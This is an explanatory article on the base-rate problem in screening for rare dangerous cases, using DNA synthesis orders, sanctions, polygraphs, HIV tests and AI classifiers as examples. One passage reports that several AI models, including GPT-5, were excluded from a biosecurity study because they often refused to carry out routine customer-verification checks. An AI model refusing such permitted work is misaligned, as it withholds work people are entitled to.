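# Why headline accuracy misleads when AI screens for rare dangerous cases

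## What does a screening system do, and what does its accuracy count?

A screening system searches a large stream of mostly harmless cases for the few that are dangerous. Companies that make DNA to order screen for toxin and virus genes among orders from ordinary laboratories. Banks screen payments for people and firms under sanctions, exporters screen buyers for links to foreign weapons programmes, and AI companies screen what users ask of their models. The harms differ widely, but the systems work in much the same way and are measured by much the same figures. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of all cases that the system labels correctly. When dangerous cases are rare, accuracy is a poor guide to whether the system finds them, with any software, because nearly all the cases it counts are harmless.

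### From a case to a decision

Screening software compares each case, such as an order, a payment, an application to ship goods, or a message to a chatbot, with a list or with patterns extracted from past examples, and gives it a score. For a payment, the score may be the similarity between the payee's name and a name on a sanctions list. For a DNA order, it may be how closely the ordered sequence matches the genes of a known pathogen. A case that scores above a threshold the operator set in advance raises an alarm. Every other case passes, usually without anyone looking at it.

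The operator has to choose the threshold. Lowering it makes more of the dangerous cases raise an alarm, but also more of the harmless ones. An operator could set it so low that every case raises an alarm, or so high that none does. When dangerous cases are rare, a system that never raises an alarm scores very well on accuracy even though it is useless.

An alarm often leads to further checks before anyone makes a final decision. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at DNA suppliers. Software first checks the sequence. If it raises an alarm, staff check whether the customer works where they say they do, whether the institution is a genuine life-science organisation, whether the e-mail domain belongs to it, whether the customer or institution appears on an export-control or sanctions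 list, and whether anyone there has done related work. A human reviewer then ships the order, rejects it or asks for more documents. A process in which only the cases flagged at one stage go on to the next is called a cascade, and the reviewer's final approval or rejection is the sign-off. A published figure may cover only one stage. Acelas and colleagues, for instance, graded how well people and AI models carried out the customer checks, but not the decision to ship.

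### Who screens, and for what

DNA suppliers have so far screened orders mostly by choice, except where export law requires it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (November 2026), a White House policy issued that month will require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers.

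A positive is a case that really is dangerous, whether or not the system flags it. In gene synthesis, that means an order that would give somebody the means to do harm with a pathogen or toxin. If the system misses it, that person receives the material. A false alarm wastes time and money. Acelas and colleagues cite an estimate of £73 for the customer check on a flagged order, compared with £0.53 for the sequence check. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, add that a cautious supplier risks losing legitimate customers. Most orders never reach the customer check. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports a trial in which over 99% of more than 150,000 genes and short DNA strands from real orders passed.

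Banks, payment firms and any other businesses that could deal with a sanctioned party are responsible for sanctions screening. They compare the names of customers and payees with government lists. A positive is a payment that would reach a sanctioned person or a company acting for one. If the system misses a positive, the money goes through and the bank could be penalized. A false alarm delays the payment of someone who may only share a name with a person on the list.

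In export control, the exporter checks the goods, the buyer and the stated use, and a government licensing office examines applications to ship controlled goods. A positive is a shipment whose real end user is, for example, a missile programme buying through a trading company. After a miss, the buyer gets equipment that the authorities can rarely recover, while a false alarm delays or prevents a lawful sale. Export control laws also apply to gene synthesis, where Beal and Alexanian describe them as the main means of enforcement in most jurisdictions.

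Companies that run AI models screen users' requests, the models' answers, or both, often with a second model as the classifier. A positive is a request for real help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack, and a miss means the user gets the help. A false alarm turns away a legitimate user. Acelas and colleagues encountered similar false alarms with customer checks intended for biosecurity. They had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, that frequently refused to do the checks and cited biosecurity concerns.

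Deciding which cases should count as positives is harder than these sketches suggest. Vaccine researchers have good reason to order sequences from dangerous pathogens. If a tester counts every such sequence as a positive, the sequence check may be right nearly every time it raises an alarm, but if the tester counts only orders from people who mean harm, almost all of those same alarms are false. Experts also do not fully agree on how to classify the sequences themselves. Beal and Alexanian report that an industry working group agreed on a label, benign or potentially dangerous, for 76.4% of the sequences it considered. The group split over 5.1% and found the rest too poorly studied to label. A test that uses only the agreed sequences leaves out the cases on which a supplier most needs guidance.

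### Four outcomes and six measures

Once it is agreed which cases count as positives, every case ends in one of four ways. A dangerous case that raises an alarm is a true positive (TP), and one that passes is a false negative (FN), or miss. A harmless case that raises an alarm is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and one that passes is a true negative (TN). The standard names can be confusing because a "false positive" is a harmless case, so it is not one of the positives.

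The basic measures are all ratios of these four counts. A set of early tornado forecasts provides an example. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast daily whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into 2,803 forecasts, 51 of them for a time and district in which a tornado occurred. Finley predicted 28 of the 51, missed the other 23, and forecast a tornado 72 times when none occurred.

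| Measure | What it is | Formula | Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | Share of all cases that are positives | (TP + FN) / all cases | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases labelled correctly | (TP + TN) / all cases | 2,708 / 2,803 = 96.6% |
| Recall (sensitivity, detection rate) | Share of positives that raise an alarm | TP / (TP + FN) | 28 / 51 = 54.9% |
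| Miss rate | Share of positives that raise no alarm | FN / (TP + FN) | 23 / 51 = 45.1% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that raise an alarm | FP / (FP + TN) | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are positives | TP / (TP + FP) | 28 / 100 = 28% |

People often mix up recall and precision. They have the same numerator, but recall divides it by the number of dangerous cases, while precision divides it by the number of alarms. Readers cannot tell from Finley's 96.6% accuracy that he caught a little over half of the tornadoes, or that a little over a quarter of his tornado warnings came true.

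Finley's paper measured success by the percentage of correct forecasts. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" all 2,803 times, without studying the weather, would have been right 98.2% of the time. According to Murphy, Gilbert argued that Finley had treated forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare.

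### A million orders

Screening for deliberate harm probably involves far lower base rates than Finley's. Suppose a DNA supplier receives 1,000,000 orders, 10 of them dangerous. (The 10 is assumed to keep the sums easy; nobody knows the real number.) One screening system never raises an alarm, and another has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Never raises an alarm | 99% recall, 1% false positive rate |
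|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders flagged | 0 | 9.9 |
| Dangerous orders missed | 10 | 0.1 |
| Harmless orders flagged | 0 | about 10,000 |
| Harmless orders passed | 999,990 | about 989,990 |
| Accuracy | 99.999% | 99% |

Fractions of an order are averages over many batches of this size. The first system has higher accuracy but catches none of the ten dangerous orders, while the second catches almost all of them.

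The reason becomes plain when accuracy is split into its two parts. Write *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

accuracy = *b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*)

With ten dangerous orders in a million, *b* is 0.00001, so recall has a weight of one in 100,000 in the sum. Going from catching no dangerous orders to catching all of them raises accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point. Almost all of the accuracy figure comes from the second term, which covers only harmless orders. If a system raises no alarms, recall and *f* are both zero and accuracy is 1 − *b*. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) gives this result for any classifier that always answers "no", and names precision as the measure that exposes such a classifier. Recall is a better measure for this purpose, because a system that raises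 no alarms has a recall of zero, while its precision is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

A detector is more accurate than the silent system only if it produces more true positives than false positives, meaning its precision is above one half. This is because each true positive corrects one of the silent system's errors, while each false positive adds a new one. In the example, a detector that caught all ten dangerous orders could raise no more than nine false alarms among the 999,990 harmless orders and still be more accurate. Finley, with 28 true positives and 72 false positives, did not meet this condition. Neither does the invented network-intrusion detector in *Imbalanced Classes*, a Linköping University course exercise. It flags 3,805 of 4,609 attacks, a recall of 83%, but also flags 14,212 harmless connections. Its accuracy is 88.3%, compared with 96.4% for a detector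 that never raises an alarm.

Accuracy can also mislead engineers while they are building the system. A machine-learning lecture at Pomona College (2025) uses the example of a million e-mails, about 30 of them phishing attempts. A program trained on such data may learn to label every message "not phishing", because doing so is 99.997% accurate. Engineers who choose the most accurate of several candidate programs may then choose one that catches no phishing.

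At £73 for each customer check, the second system's 10,000 false alarms would cost the supplier about £730,000. Accuracy can't help decide whether catching ten dangerous orders justifies that expense, because it counts an unnecessary customer check and a shipped pathogen as one error each. The US Army faced a similar question over tornado forecasts. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* recounts that General William B. Hazen ended them in 1887 because he believed a tornado prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado. Hazen may have been wrong, but he based his decision on the harm he expected, which the percentage of correct forecasts doesn't measure.

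### How these cases differ from a rare disease

Doctors use the same measures and arithmetic when they screen healthy people for rare diseases. Unlike a tumour, however, a person who wants a dangerous gene or a forbidden machine part has every reason to make the case look harmless, and can try again elsewhere if one attempt fails. Beal and Alexanian warn of "provider shopping" by bad actors among DNA suppliers. Recall measured on undisguised test cases is therefore likely to overstate the share of dangerous cases the system will catch in use.

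The other difference is that a missed order is harder to discover than a missed cancer. A patient whose cancer the scan failed to show will often fall ill and come back, and the hospital can then count the error. A missed order ships, and unless investigators find it some other way, it stays in the supplier's records as a harmless order correctly passed, which raises the measured accuracy. Finley had a mild form of this problem. Reports from more than 800 stations did not fully cover the districts, so an unreported tornado could count as a correct forecast of no tornado. Deliberate concealment can make the records much less accurate. If a system flags six of the ten dangerous orders and nobody discovers the other four, the supplier's records show six dangerous orders, all caught, and a recall of 100%.

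## Why are most alarms false even when the system is 99% accurate?

In the million-order example, the system with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate is also 99% accurate. Yet only 9.9 of its roughly 10,010 alarms are real, a precision of about 0.1%. An order that triggers an alarm is therefore almost certainly not dangerous, though an employee who sees the alarm might expect it to be.

Most alarms are false because harmless orders far outnumber dangerous ones, not because the system is faulty. It wrongly flags only 1% of harmless orders, but there are 100,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one, so it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous order.

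### Bayes' rule

The calculation works the same way for any number of cases. As before, *b* is the base rate and *f* the false positive rate; write *r* for recall. Of *N* cases, *N* × *b* are dangerous, and *N* × *b* × *r* of those raise an alarm. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) are harmless, and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of those raise an alarm too. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives precision, and *N* cancels:

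precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Bayes' rule converts the probability of an alarm given a dangerous order (recall) into the probability of a dangerous order given an alarm (precision). Bulgakov and Turchin point out that precision falls towards zero as the base rate approaches zero, unless the false positive rate is extremely small.

The formula is simpler in odds. Instead of the share of orders that are dangerous, take the ratio of dangerous orders to harmless ones. Before screening it is 10 to 999,990, or about 1 to 100,000. Among flagged orders it becomes:

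odds after an alarm = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*

Here *r* / *f* is 99, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 99, bringing them to about 1 to 1,010. The alarm is strong evidence, but the odds were so low beforehand that the order is still probably harmless.

The odds form also shows that a designer mainly has to lower the false positive rate. Recall can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 50% can at most double the odds that an alarm is real. The false positive rate can keep falling, and every tenfold cut multiplies those odds by ten. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to fall to about the base rate times recall, which in this example is 1 in 100,000.

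The same system, with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, performs very differently at four base rates:

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 1,010 |

The system labels 99% of dangerous cases and 99% of harmless cases correctly, so its accuracy is 99% whatever the mixture of the two. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, does depend on the mixture. A developer who tests the system on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases can honestly report 99% precision, but a supplier who runs it on real orders may get 0.1% because so few of those orders are dangerous.

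### Computer break-ins

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Its example assumes a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day, and two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 20 suspicious records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

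At that base rate, a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of about 66%. With 70% recall, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision would be 58%. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would reduce precision to about 2%, even if the detector missed nothing. If every ten records count as one event, that rate would give the site's only security officer 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needed a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 events or lower.

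A longer version of the article, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, and some of these also had recall below 70%. The best detectors came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson doubted they would do as well in real use, partly because one major test seemed to use much the same harmless traffic for training and evaluation.

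### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a similar calculation for screening people with a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy was using polygraphs to look for spies among its laboratory staff. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the research supported. It calculated the results for a "suspicious" threshold, meant to catch most spies, and a "friendly" one, meant to spare loyal employees. The last three rows below follow from its counts.

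| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |

Most of the people who fail are loyal at either threshold. The friendly threshold has ten times the precision, but it lets eight of the ten spies through. (How an agency should choose between such thresholds depends on the costs of each error, which the next section takes up.)

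The committee also calculated results for the same test on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Of the suspects who failed, 83% would be guilty at the suspicious threshold and 98% at the friendly one. The National Research Council found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per true alarm much more than the threshold or the quality of the test did. That number is about 1,000 times as high when one person in 1,000 is guilty as when one in two is, as the odds formula predicts. Evidence that the polygraph works on suspects is therefore a poor reason to use it on a whole workforce.

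Passing the test is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Before testing, one employee in 1,000 is a spy. Among those who pass at the friendly threshold, 8 in 9,959 are spies, or about one in 1,245. Yet after talks with federal officials, the committee believed that many of them regarded a person who passed as "cleared".

### Why people expect more from an alarm

The standard example of the mistake is a breast cancer screening problem, described in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*. One per cent of the women screened have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses Bayes' rule to show that a woman with a positive result has about a 7.8% probability of having cancer. According to *Explaining computation of predictive values*, 95 out of 100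 physicians in one study estimated this probability at between 70% and 80%.

Those estimates are close to the test's recall of 80%. The physicians probably mistook the share of cancers that test positive for the share of positive tests that are cancer. The phrase "99% accurate" can cause the same confusion because it sounds as if 99% of alarms are correct. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson admitted that the result had surprised him too.

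Whole numbers make the error easier to avoid. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and eight of those test positive, while about 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. So of the about 103 women who test positive, eight have cancer, which is about 8% rather than 80%.

Doctors who know the formula will still get the wrong answer if they start with the wrong base rate. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 doctors estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease before any test. Their median estimate for breast cancer was 10%, when the evidence pointed to 0.2%. For cervical cancer, it was 5%, when the evidence pointed to 0.01%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found overestimates among resident physicians, senior physicians and nurse practitioners. With the mammogram figures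 above, a doctor who starts from 10% and calculates correctly will put the chance of cancer after a positive result at 48%, when starting from 0.2% would give 1.6%.

### When the base rate is a guess

Nobody has figures for dangerous DNA orders or disguised payments comparable to those doctors have for diseases, because the people behind them try not to be counted. The National Research Council wrote that true base rates are never known in any kind of screening, though it thought rough limits were possible. It noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even allowing for many undetected spies, the committee was almost certain that far less than 1% of employees in the security agencies were major threats. The base rate also depends on what counts as a positive, since employees who have let something classified slip to a partner are probably much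 more common than spies. Axelsson called his own probabilities "subjective" and said that figures for real break-ins were hard to get.

A tenfold error in the estimated base rate changes precision about tenfold. If the million orders contain 100 dangerous ones instead of ten, the system flags 99 of them, and precision rises from 0.1% to about 1%. If they contain only one, precision drops to about 0.01%. In all three cases, at least 99% of the alarms are false, and the number of false alarms stays at about 10,000. The supplier can therefore decide how many reviewers it needs without knowing the base rate, although it can't tell how many dangerous orders they will find.

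Axelsson's result is more sensitive to his guess about how common break-ins are. If that guess is right, about two-thirds of alarms are real with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If break-ins are ten times as common, 95% are real, and if they are ten times rarer, only 17% are. A wrong guess matters most when the false positive rate is close to the base rate, because correcting it can then change whether most alarms are true or false.

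### Why low precision may be acceptable

The main reply to these calculations is that an alarm can be useful without being proof. If checking an alarm takes little effort and missing a dangerous case would be a disaster, a precision of 0.1% may be acceptable. The DNA supplier's staff examine only 1% of orders, and that 1% contains nearly all the dangerous ones. The National Research Council accepted this argument in principle. It said that setting a threshold to flag more people made sense where false alarms did relatively little harm, and that turning away a would-be baggage screener probably does less harm than turning away a nuclear physicist.

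The argument fails if reviewers have no better evidence than the alarm itself. Doctors can follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy. The committee found no equivalent for the polygraph, and so no ready way to find the eight spies among the 1,606 people who failed, except to investigate each one in detail.

It also matters who a false alarm harms. The European Union screens airline passengers' booking records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that even at 99.9% accuracy the system would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year. EU law requires a person to check each match, but Wernick and colleagues object that neither the law nor the EU's top court addresses the base-rate problem. The public may be less concerned. Wernick and colleagues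 estimated from a survey of 1,550 adults in Finland that people would accept a false positive rate of 14.7% for air travel, nearly 150 times the rate behind the 500,000 estimate. They suggest that Finns' trust in the authorities may explain this, but also that people may find it hard to consider harm to others.

### How a cascade raises the base rate

Banks and AI companies often put a second automated screen between the first alarm and the human reviewer. In such a cascade, the second screen has a much higher base rate than the first. In the running example, about 10,010 orders reach the second screen and 9.9 of them are dangerous, or roughly 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

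Suppose the second screen has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. It flags 9.4 of the 9.9 dangerous orders and 200 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers have about 209 alarms to check instead of 10,010, and 4.5% are real. The second screen multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 95 / 2, or 47.5. A third screen with the same rates would leave 8.9 true alarms and four false ones, so 69% of the remaining alarms would be real.

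Adding screens lowers recall from 99% with one screen to 94% with two and 89% with three, because an order that passes any one screen gets no further check.

HIV testing shows the same effect. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) models the results of testing 100,000 people. If two consecutive positive tests are enough for a diagnosis, 99.6% of diagnoses are correct when 10% of those tested have HIV, but only 91.2% are correct when 0.5% have it. The number of false diagnoses barely changes, from 43 to 48, but there are far fewer true ones. Requiring a third positive test raises the share of correct diagnoses to 99.8% when 0.5% have HIV. It adds less than $400 to a total cost of about $364,000, because only 542 people need the third test, and it misses about one more infection. WHO has recommended three tests in every country since 2019, because fewer than 5% of people now test positive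 in most testing services.

### When both screens err on the same cases

The figure of 209 alarms is optimistic. It is correct only if the second screen wrongly flags 2% of the harmless orders it receives, but a tester would normally measure that 2% on harmless orders in general. The only harmless orders the second screen receives are those the first one flagged. Many of these will be unusual in the same way, such as a vaccine laboratory's order for part of a dangerous virus. If both screens compare sequences with similar lists, the second will probably flag many of them again.

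Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same error:

joint error rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two checkers' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both checkers err on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the more accurate checker errs only where the other does too.

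In the DNA example the error rates are the two false positive rates, 1% and 2%. The formula then gives these results, assuming that 9.4 dangerous orders still get through to the reviewers:

| Correlation between the screens' false alarms | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | about 1,600 | 0.6% |
| 0.26 | about 3,800 | 0.2% |
| 0.70 (the maximum possible) | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

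Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two screens' errors leaves reviewers with eight times as many false alarms as independent errors would. If the errors were independent, the rate at which both screens flagged the same harmless case would be the product of two small error rates, which is so small that even a slight overlap in their errors exceeds it. At the maximum correlation, the second screen removes no false alarms.

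The 0.26 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between AI models from different families, using one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Within a family, the average was 0.36. The models were judging whether statements were true and erred much more often than a screen with a 1% false positive rate, so 0.26 is only a rough guide to what a DNA supplier might see.

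Different HIV tests can react wrongly to the same samples. Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, ran eight rapid tests on blood samples from six African clinics, including 1,474 samples without HIV. One widely used test reacted wrongly to 124 of the 1,474, and another to 61. If their errors had been independent, both tests would have reacted wrongly to about five of the same samples. They did so on 46, a correlation of about 0.5. Kosack and colleagues then simulated cascades that all began with the same test. At one clinic, precision ranged from 75.8% to 98.7% depending on which tests came next, partly because some of those tests were better and partly because some shared fewer errors with the first.

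In a cascade, it does less harm when both screens tend to miss the same dangerous orders. The second screen can miss only dangerous orders that the first one caught, and if those are easier to recognise, it may miss fewer than 5% of them.

Adding more AI checkers may not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculated that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

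WHO advises countries to try out HIV tests together before buying them and to choose the combination with the fewest shared false reactions. A DNA supplier could similarly run a proposed second screen on the first screen's false alarms and count how many it clears. A check on the customer would probably clear more of them than another sequence check, because it relies on different evidence.

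## Which measures say more than accuracy, and what does each hide?

A supplier choosing between two screens, or between two thresholds for one screen, would like a single figure to compare them by. Accuracy is a poor one, and precision and recall usually move in opposite directions when the threshold changes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures for medical AI models alone. Some are calculated at one threshold, and others use a system's scores at every possible threshold. To calculate expected cost, the supplier must also decide how bad missing a dangerous order is compared with a false alarm.

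### Balanced accuracy, the F-score and the Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy averages recall and the share of harmless cases that pass. The F-score combines recall with precision. The Matthews correlation combines all four outcomes into a number between −1 and 1. The table gives all three measures for the two systems in the million-order example and for Finley's tornado forecasts.

| Measure | Formula | Never raises an alarm | 99% recall, 1% false positive rate | Finley |
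|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 | 50% | 99% | 76% |
| F-score (F1) | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.37 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0 by convention | 0.03 | 0.38 |

All of these measures expose the silent system, but they can mislead in other ways. The other system's balanced accuracy is 99% whether one order in two is dangerous or one in 100,000, so a supplier can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* that a system with high balanced accuracy can still raise more false alarms than staff can handle.

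Balanced accuracy also hides how it weighs misses against false alarms. If ten orders in a million are dangerous, missing one lowers balanced accuracy by five percentage points, as much as wrongly flagging 99,999 harmless orders. That weighting may be reasonable for a pathogen, but it depends only on the base rate. If one order in ten were dangerous, a miss would count as much as nine false alarms.

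The F-score has a different weakness. When precision is tiny, F1 is roughly twice the precision, and recall hardly affects it. Suppose the supplier raises the threshold, so that recall drops from 99% to 50% and the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5%. The system now misses five of the ten dangerous orders instead of almost none, yet F1 rises slightly, from 0.00198 to 0.00199. A more general version gives recall extra weight:

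F*β* = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall)

The score rises even with *β* = 2, a common choice for people who care more about recall. Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 measures for two properties. A model with the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and the measure should either assess only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that lacked both properties.

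The Matthews correlation handles the same change better, falling from 0.031 to 0.022. When positives are rare, it is close to the square root of precision times recall. But a score of 0.031 makes the system look nearly worthless, even though it puts 99% of the dangerous orders into 1% of the stream.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, simulated events with probabilities from one in 100 to one in a million. As events became rarer, the thresholds that maximized F1, the Matthews correlation or accuracy moved towards the extremes of flagging everything or nothing. Guidance on these measures still conflicts. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a set of reporting guidelines, calls F1 and the Matthews correlation "particularly important for imbalanced datasets".

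### The ROC curve and its area

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a system's recall against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives an area of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the area is 0.934 whether 50% or 5% of cases are positive, but precision falls from 94.4% to 47.2%. The area is therefore useful for comparing how well systems separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, but a supplier can't use it to work out what share of alarms will be real.

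The area under the ROC curve also covers thresholds that nobody could use. A team that can review 100 orders in every million must keep the false positive rate below about 0.01%, which limits it to the leftmost ten-thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis.

Two hypothetical systems score the same million orders, ten of them dangerous. System A scores six dangerous orders above every harmless one, but ranks the other four below 30,000 harmless orders. System B ranks all ten below 10,000 harmless orders and above the rest. The ROC area is one minus the share of harmless orders that score higher than a dangerous order, averaged over the ten dangerous orders. That average is 1.2% for System A (4 × 3% / 10) and 1% for System B, so their ROC areas are about 0.988 and 0.99.

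| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Dangerous orders among the top 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Precision in the top 100 | 6% | 0% |
| Dangerous orders among the top 10,010 | 6 | 10 |
| Precision in the top 10,010 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

A supplier that chose by ROC area would buy System B. If its team could review only 100 orders, it would find no dangerous orders with System B but six with System A. System B would be the better choice if the team had enough staff to review 10,010.

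Similar reversals occur with real data. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, searched heart recordings for signs of a rare rhythm disorder. On one validation set, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the highest ROC area of three methods (0.976) but put the fewest true cases near the top of its list. That set had only 13 true cases, and on a larger one logistic regression no longer had the highest ROC area.

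### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve shows the precision at each level of recall. Researchers usually summarize it by average precision, which approximates the area under the curve. This is the mean of the precision values measured at each dangerous case, going down a list ranked from highest score to lowest. System A has an average precision of 0.60 and System B 0.00055. A system with random scores would get about the base rate, here 0.00001.

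In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) made an influential case for precision-recall curves. When harmless cases vastly outnumber dangerous ones, thousands of extra false alarms barely raise the false positive rate but greatly reduce precision. In one of their examples, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the system with the better ROC area (0.875 against 0.813) had a precision-recall area of 0.038, against 0.514 for the other. They also proved that if one system's ROC curve is never below another's, neither is its precision-recall curve on the same data. So the two kinds of curve can disagree about which system is better only when the systems' curves cross, as those of Systems A and B do.

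In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued that people misread ROC plots because a low false positive rate looks reassuring even when most alarms are false. A precision-recall plot directly shows the share of alarms that are real.

### Is either area better for rare cases?

Many researchers concluded that the precision-recall area is simply the better measure when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this. They rewrite both areas as averages over thresholds, with one threshold at the score of each dangerous case:

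ROC area = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of (false positive rate / alarm rate)

Here *b* is the base rate and the alarm rate is the share of all cases above the threshold. Dividing by the alarm rate makes a harmless case near the top of the list, where alarms are few, count for much more than one further down. Swapping a dangerous case with the harmless one just above it raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the list, but it raises the precision-recall area more near the top.

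McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on how people will use the system, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend the precision-recall area where false positives are the bigger problem, as when chemists can test only a few candidate drugs. Where misses are worse, as in early cancer screening, they recommend the ROC area, because the operator will set a low threshold and mistakes among the highest-scoring cases won't change which cancers the system misses.

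The precision-recall area can also favour some groups over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of several random changes to a model. Choosing by precision-recall area improved the model for the first group but worsened it for the second, while choosing by ROC area improved it for both. The effect was milder on real data, and mixed where the groups had similar base rates. If dangerous orders are rarer from universities than from unknown buyers, a DNA supplier that chooses a screen by precision-recall area might therefore get one that works well on orders from unknown buyers but poorly on orders from universities.

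Van Calster and colleagues also defend the ROC area. They see "no grounds" for calling it misleading, since it is meant to measure how well a model separates the two kinds of case. They object that the precision-recall area mixes this ability with the base rate and leaves out true negatives. But they add that no ROC area, however high, shows that a model is useful.

Neither the ROC area nor the precision-recall area accounts for how many orders a team can review. The advice to use the ROC area when misses are harmful works only if the operator can review the extra cases that a low threshold flags. A missed pathogen could do great harm, yet a team that can review only 100 orders needs System A, which has the lower ROC area. The precision-recall area would mislead a team that can review 10,010, because it favours System A by about 1,000 to one although System B finds four more dangerous orders.

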